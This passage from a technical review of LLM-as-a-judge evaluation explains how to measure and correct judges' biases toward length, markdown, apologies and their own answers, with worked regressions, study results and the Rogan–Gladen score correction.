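| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% |
| Two human annotators | | 57% |

This method assumes that the rewriting preserved the content and that readers gain nothing from the format. The human choices, which test the second assumption, suggest that a small part of the preference for markdown is legitimate but that, for four of the five judges, most of it is bias. The human figure is uncertain by about 13 percentage points, and the annotators agreed on only 53% of pairs. If the true human figure were 70%, Llama would hardly be biased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still would be.

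The preference also varied with the topic. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude had no preference and GPT-4o preferred prose (−0.45). GPT-4o's overall score is low partly because it averages preferences in opposite directions, so it doesn't mean that format has little effect on individual verdicts.

*Auditing the Judge*, a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University dated November 2026, looks for such features without a prepared list. Its method, HUB-J, finds possible biases in cases where the judge disagreed with humans. It then takes cases where they agreed, rewrites the answers to have one of these features, and counts how often the verdict changes. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the figures. The first step used 1,830 cases in which the human graders unanimously disagreed with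 the judge. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. Emphasizing implementation reversed 19.6%, a professional tone 15.4%, technical jargon 8.3% and a narrative structure 7.9%. For GPT-4o, the list format reversed 39.4%, and changing the length reversed 36.6% in a separate test.

These rates are upper limits on the bias because a judge sometimes changes its verdict when it sees the same pair twice, and rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list may add content as well as bullet points.

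Zhou and colleagues tried to keep quality fixed in JudgeBiasBench, their benchmark of 12 kinds of bias. For each kind, they took 500 pairs with human preference labels, inserted a cue such as attractive formatting or a confident tone, and used a strong language model to discard pairs in which the change had reversed the correct preference. Their bias measure covers only the pairs that a judge got right before the change. Susceptibility varied considerably among the 18 judges they tested.

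The filter relies on the checking model not sharing the bias under test. Counting only originally correct verdicts excludes errors due to ignorance but still includes lucky guesses. An unbiased judge that chose at random would get half of the original pairs right, then get half of those wrong after the change. Running the unchanged pairs a second time would show how many verdicts flip without any change.

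### Comparing the judge with human preferences

An evaluator can also compare the judge's verdicts with human ones without editing the answers. If the judge and humans agree on pairs of about equal length, but the judge picks the longer answer more often than humans do on the other pairs, the excess is verbosity bias. The evaluator doesn't have to write filler or decide in advance how much length should count. But the method needs human labels, and it assumes that equal-length pairs resemble the rest in topic and difficulty.

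Comparing a judge's choices with people's can reveal preferences that evaluators might not think to test. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), human readers preferred stories from reasoning models in 55.2% of comparisons, while the judge preferred them in 98.3%. Across 120 stories, the judge tended to give higher scores on most criteria to stories with shorter sentences. The correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70. Human preferences were less broadly correlated with such surface features. These correlations don't prove that sentence length caused the scores, but an evaluator can test this by changing the sentence length in a story and having the judge score it again.

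Few pairs of answers have exactly equal length, so a regression is more practical than discarding the rest. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that each answer has an unobserved human preference score and model the judge's departures from it as a linear function of chosen features. If length is one of those features, its coefficient measures how much more the judge rewards length than humans do.

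### The length-controlled regression

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known length correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The score is the average probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model. The paper showed that verbosity easily changed this score. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.3% against its own standard answers when told to give as much detail as possible, and 22.9% when told to be concise.

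They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds(m beats b) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x

Here m is the evaluated model, b the baseline and x the instruction.

The first term is the evaluated model's general advantage over the baseline, like the difference in ability in the Bradley–Terry model.

The second term is the effect of length. Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The function tanh rises almost in proportion at first and then flattens, so each further paragraph adds less. It is 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two, and never exceeds 1. Each evaluated model has its own coefficient φ, which measures how strongly the judge's preference follows length.

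The third term allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. In this term, γ_x is the instruction's difficulty for the baseline, and ψ_m − ψ_b measures how much that difficulty affects the comparison. Including the term makes the other estimates more precise.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ_x from all models together, then fit the remaining terms for each model separately, so adding a model doesn't change existing scores. To correct a score, they set d to zero, which removes the second term, and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. A model still scores exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the model and baseline still turns 60% into 40%.

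Suppose a model wins 62% of its comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.49. Its answers are typically one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.42, so length contributes 0.42 × 0.76 = 0.32. Without the length term, the log-odds are 0.49 − 0.32 = 0.17, or a win rate of 54%. (The real calculation removes the term instruction by instruction, so it can give a slightly different figure.)

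On the real leaderboard, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. An older GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A Mistral model whose answers were more than twice as long fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and dropped eight places.

Dubois and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones. The length-balanced score averages the win rate on questions where the model's answer was longer with the win rate on questions where it was shorter. The length-normalised score divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length.

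| Score | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation with the verbosity of the prompt | Gain from truncating bad answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and has a p-value of 0.07, so it is only suggestive. The test covers one judge prompt and one benchmark, whose instructions are in fairly simple English.

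### When the correction goes too far

The adjusted 54% estimates the win rate if both models wrote answers of the same length, and the raw 62% is how often the judge prefers the model's answers as they are. Neither is the rate at which people would choose the model. If the extra length raised the log-odds of winning by 0.19 with people and by 0.32 with the judge, the judge's excess would be only 0.13. Subtracting that from the raw log-odds gives 0.36, or a win rate of 59%. The full length correction would then understate the model's win rate with people by five points.

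The closer match with Chatbot Arena suggests that the judge favored length more than the Arena's voters did, or that developers had exploited its bias. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to length, since the voters probably like detail too.

The correction is too large whenever the extra length adds content that users want. The regression estimates the effect of length from how verdicts vary across instructions. If a model writes most on the subjects it knows best, the length coefficient absorbs part of the effect of that knowledge. When a model's answers are always much longer than the baseline's, no comparisons are near equal length, and the adjusted figure is an extrapolation.

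Dubois and colleagues deliberately built a case of over-correction. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. This useless model had a raw score of 3.7%. Because its short answers lost and its long ones won, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. To limit over-correction, they penalise large values of the length coefficient φ, so that the model term explains poor performance first and length explains only what remains. The penalty reduced the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

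### Adding style to the regression

Dubois and colleagues point out that other biases can enter the same regression as extra features. Chatbot Arena made a similar adjustment in 2024, under the name style control. It adds to the Bradley–Terry model the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, list items and bold passages:

log-odds(i beats j) = s_i − s_j + β₁·(length) + β₂·(headings) + β₃·(lists) + β₄·(bold)

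Each bracket is a rescaled difference between the answers. The ranking uses only the abilities s, which estimate how the models would compare if their answers matched in length and formatting.

The votes in Chatbot Arena come from people, so style control removes a human preference for style. Applying the same formula to a judge's verdicts removes both the preference the judge shares with people and the judge's excess. To correct only the excess, an evaluator needs human votes on comparable pairs and has to subtract the human style coefficients from the judge's.

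A single coefficient for each feature also assumes that the feature has the same effect on every kind of task. In Soumik's test, Claude's preference for markdown was +1.00 on mathematics and zero on creative writing. An average correction would be too small for mathematics and would create a bias against markdown in creative writing. Long answers tend to contain more headings and lists, so the data may give a clear estimate of the four features' combined effect but poor estimates of their separate effects.

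*Auditing the Judge* also uses regression to estimate the effects of bias and remove them from verdicts, without retraining the judge. According to EconoTimes, this reversed about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by bias.

### Changing the prompt

An evaluator can also try to make the judge less biased before it gives a verdict. Soumik compared nine ways of running a judge, from a plain prompt to panels of several models, and published the main results for the plain prompt and four alternatives. With the rubric, the judge gives scores on five criteria, and with the reasoning prompt, it gives a step-by-step analysis. The combined method uses both, shows the answers in both orders, and declares a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows how often each judge agreed with humans on 400 pairs from MT-Bench.

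| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Five judges and four alternatives give 20 comparisons with the plain prompt, and on average one would pass the usual 5% test by chance. After a correction for this, only two gains are significant in a paired test, those of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method. In a regression on the same verdicts, Claude's gain from reasoning is also significant. The other gains may still be real, because 400 pairs are too few to reliably detect differences below 4 or 5 percentage points.

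Improving a judge's agreement did not always reduce its bias. The combined method gave Claude its largest gain in agreement, but raised its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73 and moved its score on padded pairs from −0.12 to +0.14. Reasoning cut Claude's markdown preference to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but raised GPT-4o's preference for padded answers from −0.04 to +0.26. No method reduced verbosity bias in all five judges.

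Some of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash may come from declaring more ties. Humans declared a tie on 24% of the pairs, while Flash did so on 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with the combined method. Every pair in LLMBar has a clear winner, so a tie is always wrong there. Showing the answers in both orders and declaring a tie when the two verdicts conflicted lowered agreement on LLMBar by 11.1 points for GPT-4o, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.5 for Llama. Reasoning raised Claude's agreement on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

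Soumik recommends converting all answers to one format before judging, or telling the judge to disregard format. Conversion removes the cause of the bias, but also any benefit the formatting had for the reader. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so they tested judges that newer models have since replaced.

### Safety judges and apologies

When a judge decides which of two answers is safer, wording can matter far more than length. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, sexual content and similar subjects. The judges compared each answer with a copy that differed only in one cue, so the correct verdict was always a tie. In one test, the copy opened with an apology and a statement that the chatbot could not respond, but still complied in full, for example with ten tweets claiming that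 chemtrails are real.

GPT-4 Turbo had a net preference of +97, on a scale from −100 to +100, for calling the version with the apology safer. GPT-4o scored +83 and Claude 3 Haiku +67. Command R more often called the version without the apology safer, scoring −49, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral at −2. Lengthening an answer without changing its meaning had much less effect, with scores between −25 and +8, and most judges preferred the shorter version.

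In a second test closer to normal use, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added the cue to every answer from one of two models and measured the change in that model's win rate. The apology added 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, 13 with GPT-4o and 12 with GPT-4o mini. Lengthening the answers never changed the win rate by more than 2 points. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that earlier studies found more verbosity bias because their longer answers also differed in quality.

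High agreement with human labels doesn't rule out this bias. If 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge that only detects apologies will agree with most of the labels. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges with higher agreement were not necessarily more robust, and that using a panel of judges improved robustness but didn't remove the bias.

Adding apologies to the regression as another style feature would be risky. Most apologies in real data come with a refusal, so the coefficient would absorb much of the true difference in safety, and models that properly refuse would lose credit for refusing. To separate the effect of apologising from the effect of refusing, an evaluator needs some answers that apologise and then comply, and some that refuse without apologising.

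### Traces of bias inside the judge

Xu, Li and colleagues looked for bias in the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes a text. They took 4,500 questions, added seven kinds of cue to the answers without changing their content, and had seven judges score them from 1 to 10. One cue was a note saying that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by 0.36 points on average for GPT-4.1 and by 0.94 for Qwen3 14B, while favourable cues raised them by 0.25 at most. When Llama 3.1 8B was the judge, the note lowered scores by 1.03 points on medical questions and 2.46 on common-sense questions, so a constant correction would fit neither.

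For three open-weight judges, Xu, Li and colleagues computed the typical change in activations when a cue lowered the score. Adding this change to the activations for an answer without the cue lowered its score, as the cue did. Subtracting it when the answer contained the cue nearly restored the original score. Random changes of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. The researchers regard this as a test of cause and effect, not as a method for correcting scores.

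The activations can also be used to detect distorted scores. On three question sets not used in fitting, a simple detector distinguished fair scores from those that a cue had lowered by at least one point with an AUC of 0.82. This is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen distorted score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen fair one, and chance level is 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63. A more elaborate detector did better on familiar question sets (0.93) but worse on the new ones (0.75). An evaluator could use the simple detector to choose which answers human graders should check, but only if the judge's activations are accessible. The detector was also trained on artificial cues, and an answer that is long because its author had more to add may produce different activations.

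## Measuring a judge's preference for its own answers

A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may simply be good. To measure self-preference, an evaluator needs an independent estimate of how good the answers are.

### Separating bias from merit

Self-preference is the judge's excess over human ratings on its own answers, minus its excess on other models' answers:

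self-preference = (J_own − H_own) − (J_other − H_other)

Suppose a judge and a group of humans grade the same answers out of 10. J is the judge's average rating, and H is the average human rating.

| | Judge | Humans | Judge's excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | 8.1 | 7.6 | +0.5 |
| Other models' answers | 7.0 | 7.1 | −0.1 |
| Difference | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The judge rates its own answers 1.1 points above the others. Humans also rate them higher, by 0.5 points, so 0.5 of the gap is merit and 0.6 is bias. Comparing the judge's ratings of its own answers with its ratings of the others is necessary because judges differ in severity. A judge that overrates every answer by 0.5 points, for example, has no self-preference.

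If each excess has an uncertainty of 0.15, as in the earlier example with 100 graded answers, the uncertainty of the self-preference is √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.21.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, turn the same idea into a regression:

J = α + δ + β·H + γ·(own answer) + λ·(same family) + η + error

α is the general level, δ is the judge's severity, and η is the level of each grading criterion. γ is the self-preference, and λ is the preference for other models of the same family, such as one GPT model grading another. β is how many points the judge's rating rises when the human rating rises by one. If β = 1, γ in the example is 0.6. If β = 0.8, the human gap of 0.5 corresponds to only 0.4 on the judge's scale, so γ is 0.7.

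Noise in the human ratings makes the fitted β too small. If β is fitted at 0.5 when its true value is 1, the regression attributes only 0.25 of the gap to merit and gives a self-preference of 0.85. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variable human ratings can inflate their estimates. They had three people grade each of 5,364 answers from nine models. All three agreed 81% of the time, but chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28 because most ratings were high.

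The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from their own model families. The effects were small, but about as large as the 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, so they could change which of the two ranked higher.

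### Recognising one's own text

One early explanation was that judges favour their own text because they recognise it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B. Each model summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contained human summaries. The researchers showed a model two summaries and asked either which was better or which it had written. They asked with the summaries in both orders and averaged the probabilities. By "recognise" they meant only that a model could pick out its own text, not that it had any notion of itself.

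GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and all three models tended to prefer their own summaries. In pairwise judging, this preference was inferred without human ratings. If GPT-4 gives its own summaries a 60% chance of being better than Llama's, and Llama gives its own a 55% chance of being better than GPT-4's, the two figures add up to 115%. They would add up to 100% if the judges agreed about quality. A sum above 100% means that each judge rates its own summaries higher than the other judge does, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong.

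The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to identify their own summaries, and both exceeded 90% accuracy. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose linearly with self-recognition, even when the training and test articles came from different collections.

This correlation could arise without recognition causing the preference. Better summaries after training probably don't explain it, since judges preferred the new summaries to the old ones only 46% of the time. Models trained on something unrelated, such as counting vowels, lay on the same line. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels showing who had written each summary, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries falsely labelled as their own on one collection. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2. They concluded that recognition probably contributes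 to self-preference, but that the correlation alone could not prove it.

### Real differences in quality

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming instead of summaries. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Models that were better at a task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82, but they were also better judges. In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own, its own was correct 97% of the time.

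When its own answer was wrong and the other was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own in 86% of mathematics comparisons and 73% of factual ones. Chen and colleagues concluded that strong models mostly prefer their own answers for good reason, but are more biased than weaker models on the questions they get wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that these errors may have nothing to do with authorship. A judge that can't solve a problem is also bad at grading solutions to it, and may choose a wrong answer whoever wrote it. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and had the judge compare it with the same correct answer. For open-ended tasks, a panel of other models decided which answers were inferior. They measured self-preference as the difference between how often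 the judge chose its own inferior answer and how often it chose the substitute. They repeated four earlier studies with this method, using 16 models and 37,448 comparisons.

| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer | Chooses the substitute | Self-preference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
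| Llama 3.1 8B, factual questions | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

On average, the substitute accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The results varied widely between judges. More than a third of Qwen2.5 72B's measured bias in mathematics remained, although this rests on only 20 questions. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

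The method may also remove too much. If the substitute comes from the judge's own family, subtracting it removes any family preference along with the judge's uncertainty.

### Capability and self-preference

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that using a very capable judge does not avoid self-preference. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the answers from 0 to 10. Each model then chose between its own answer and one whose average grade was within 0.25 points, with each pair shown in both orders. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is the share of pairs of two other models' answers in which the model chose an arbitrarily designated answer both times.

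LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%, a bias of +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%, a bias of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were nearly neutral. Among the 13 models that could reliably identify a clearly better answer, six favoured their own, four favoured others' and three were neutral. A model's bias showed no clear relationship with the quality of its answers.

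This is compatible with the results of Chen and colleagues, because a strong model can be right in most of its votes for its own answers and still favor them when the alternative is equally good. Roytburg and colleagues also found that larger models kept more of their bias after the correction.

The answers in Yang and colleagues' pairs were probably less equal in quality than intended. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer grades that differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. When a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy grade, the strong model's answer is probably better, so strong models' bias scores still partly reflect the quality of their answers. The baseline also corrects for less than Yang and colleagues say. Their formula counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the chosen one, so the baseline is always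 half the share of stable verdicts. It can't remove the effect of a preference for long answers, so a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would appear to favour its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote them. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

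Comparing ranks instead of raw scores removes differences in how harshly judges score. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them 2.22 places higher, so comparing raw scores would have made it look biased against itself. Win rates are misleading too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answer above a competitor's in only 19% of comparisons because its answers were weak, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

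The figure of 1.22 is slightly too high as a measure of how far each judge lifts its own answer. The outside judges' ranks are also biased, because a judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by a total of one place. Allowing for this reduces the average to about 1.07. The comparison also assumes that the outside judges are right on average, and Ansari and colleagues had not finished the physician review that would test this.

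Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced the average bias by 0.09 places, so most of it doesn't depend on names. Length and style are possible causes, since a judge may reward the kind of answer it would write. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed style from the task by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then graded their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own choices higher grades. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the choices and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same grade.

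But labels alone changed the grades. A selection received about 0.4 points more when labeled as the judge's own than when labeled as another language model's, whether or not the label was true. All ten judges showed this effect. Ansari and colleagues' test used model names as labels, and a judge may not connect its own name with itself. Hiding authorship is still a sensible precaution, but it can't remove a preference that comes from the text.

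### Excluding related judges

An evaluator can bar each model from grading its own answers and those of its developer's other models. This removes direct self-preference, but it gives each evaluated model a different set of judges. Suppose three models all deserve a 7 and also serve as the judges. Judge A is 0.5 points too strict, B is accurate and C is 0.5 points too generous. If each judge skips its own answers, A's average is 7.25, B's is 7.0 and C's is 6.75. A scores highest only because it is the strictest judge and doesn't grade itself. The evaluator can avoid this by using the same unrelated judges for every model.

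Even an unrelated judge may favour models that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how often they gave the same answers to multiple-choice questions, after allowing for their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓ = 65% of them. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 0.57. (The published measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

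Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to the same questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges marked more answers right when the model was more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because similar models might also be more accurate, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

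This can happen even if the judge has no preference for a particular style. Without an answer key, a judge relies on what it believes, so it will accept another model's mistake if it would have made the same one. Giving the judge a reference answer, where one exists, should therefore help.

It is also hard to know which models are related. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), developers often train models on text written by other models, and most don't disclose their training data. A judge may then favour a competitor's model that learned from the judge's output, so brand names are only a rough guide to which models are related. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined judges that also read images and found signs of mutual preference among four Qwen-based models in nine of the 12 pairings of judge and evaluated model.

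Goel and colleagues' measure requires only a model's answers to a shared set of questions, not knowledge of its history. An evaluator could use it to choose dissimilar judges. But the researchers also found that models made more similar mistakes as they became more capable, so suitable judges may become harder to find.

### Subtracting a fitted term

When human ratings are available, Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend subtracting the fitted self-preference and family terms from the judge's scores. In the worked example, subtracting 0.6 lowers the judge's average score for its own answers from 8.1 to 7.5. This reduces its lead over the other models to 0.5, the same as in the human ratings.

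This correction works only for answers like those used to estimate its terms. In their data, most models showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more on logical correctness than on most other criteria. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers especially harshly on faithfulness to the source text, so its average self-preference would be the wrong correction for the other criteria.

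The bias may also fall mostly on answers the judge got wrong. Subtracting the average bias would then correct the model's overall score but distort individual grades, as with the judge that was too generous only on poor answers.

The regression also assumes that, apart from self-preference, the judge and humans have the same preferences. If the judge favors long answers more than humans do but writes short ones, its preference for length can hide its self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues added a length term to check this, and their estimates hardly changed.

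### Panels of judges

Averaging over judges from several developers reduces self-preference. If one of three judges overrates its own answers by 0.6 points, the panel overrates them by 0.2. This remaining bias leaves the ranking unchanged only if every model gains equally from it. In Ansari and colleagues' panel of eight, GPT-5.6 Sol's vote for itself would improve its average rank by about 0.37 places, while Qwen 3.8 27B's vote for itself would improve its rank by 0.04.

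Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share. The judges described earlier came from three developers (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and none rated its own provider's models. Their verbosity ratings still tracked raw length at 0.87, against 0.44 for humans, so these two precautions together didn't remove the reliance on length.

The true difference between judges and humans is probably smaller. The median model had only 37 human ratings, and the reliability of the average verbosity ratings was 0.31. At that reliability, even a perfect relationship with length would produce a correlation of only about √0.31 = 0.56. Correcting for the noise raises the human correlation from 0.44 to roughly 0.44/0.56 = 0.79. The finding is good evidence that all three judges rely heavily on length when rating verbosity, but weaker evidence that humans rely on it much less. It also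 applies only to ratings of verbosity, not quality.

Studies of panels' errors show the problem more directly. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could bring the total above 1/0.391 = 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

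In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges, and they still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed. Treating their votes as independent can produce a false finding. In one example with 1,000 votes on 100 pairs, doing so gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

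Adding more copies of the same judge helps even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that one copy of Qwen3-1.7B was right on 46.3% of LLMBar's pairs, three copies on 47.5% and five on 48.2%. Mixing model families under the same prompt did not make the errors independent either.

A mixed panel of judges helps against self-preference, because that bias differs between judges, but human labels are still needed to check for biases the judges share.

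### Changing how the judge decides

The evaluator can also try to reduce self-preference in the judge itself. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with substitute answers, the effect was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in some Qwen models.

Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority choice. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 70%, so the bias of the other three fell by less than 20% on average.

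Steering changes the judge's activations directly. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own news summaries with those of GPT-3.5. Three judges from other developers decided by majority which summary was better. The researchers computed a vector that pointed from biased verdicts toward unbiased ones, either by averaging the difference in activations between the two groups of verdicts or by optimising the vector to produce the desired verdicts. They then added it to the judge's activations at one layer. The table shows how many of the judge's original verdicts each method reversed. The steering results are for vectors computed without telling the judge who wrote the summaries.

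| Method | Wrong votes for itself | Correct votes for itself | Correct votes for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Steering, optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on preferred verdicts | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |

A perfect method would reverse all the votes in the first column and none in the other two. Steering corrected nearly all the judge's wrong votes for itself but also reversed many correct votes. With 100 votes of each kind, the averaged vector would correct 97 votes and spoil 110, and the optimised vector would correct 97 and spoil 97. Fine-tuning would correct 49 and spoil 19, making it the only one of the four methods to improve the judge overall. The experiment covered one small judge and one collection of articles. Steering, like other methods that use activations, doesn't work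 on closed models.

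## Correcting an overall score with human-labelled answers

Each remedy so far deals with one known bias. With human-labelled answers, an evaluator can correct an overall score for all of the judge's errors together, including those with unknown causes. The method comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for screening tests that miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. It requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which the evaluator measures on a calibration set. It can't show which individual verdicts are wrong.

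### How the judge's errors change the raw score

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity q1 of 0.9 and a specificity q0 of 0.7, and grades 1,000 answers of which half are correct.

| | Marked correct | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 500 correct answers | 450 | 50 |
| 500 incorrect answers | 150 | 350 |
| Total | 600 | 400 |

The true accuracy is 0.50, but the raw score is 0.60. In general, if θ is the true accuracy and p the raw score, the judge's "correct" marks come partly from correct answers that it accepts and partly from incorrect answers that it accepts by mistake:

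p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)·(1 − q0)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = (1 − q0) + θ·(q0 + q1 − 1)

The last bracket is Youden's J. For this judge J is 0.6, so p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model that gets everything wrong scores 0.30, a perfect model scores 0.90, and each 10-point gain in true accuracy raises the raw score by only 6 points. If J were 0, every model would get the same raw score.

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

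θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.50.

The raw score is correct at only one true accuracy, which is 0.75 for this judge. At that accuracy, the judge rejects 75 of 750 correct answers and accepts 75 of 250 incorrect ones, so the errors cancel. The raw score is too high below 0.75 and too low above it. A judge can therefore make 150 errors in 1,000 answers and still match the human score for one model, but be 10 points off for another.

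### The uncertainty of the corrected score

The corrected score depends on three estimates, and each has its own sampling error. A small error in p changes θ by 1/J times as much. An error in q0 changes it by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and an error in q1 by −θ/J times as much. If the test answers and the calibration answers are independent, the squared uncertainties add up to

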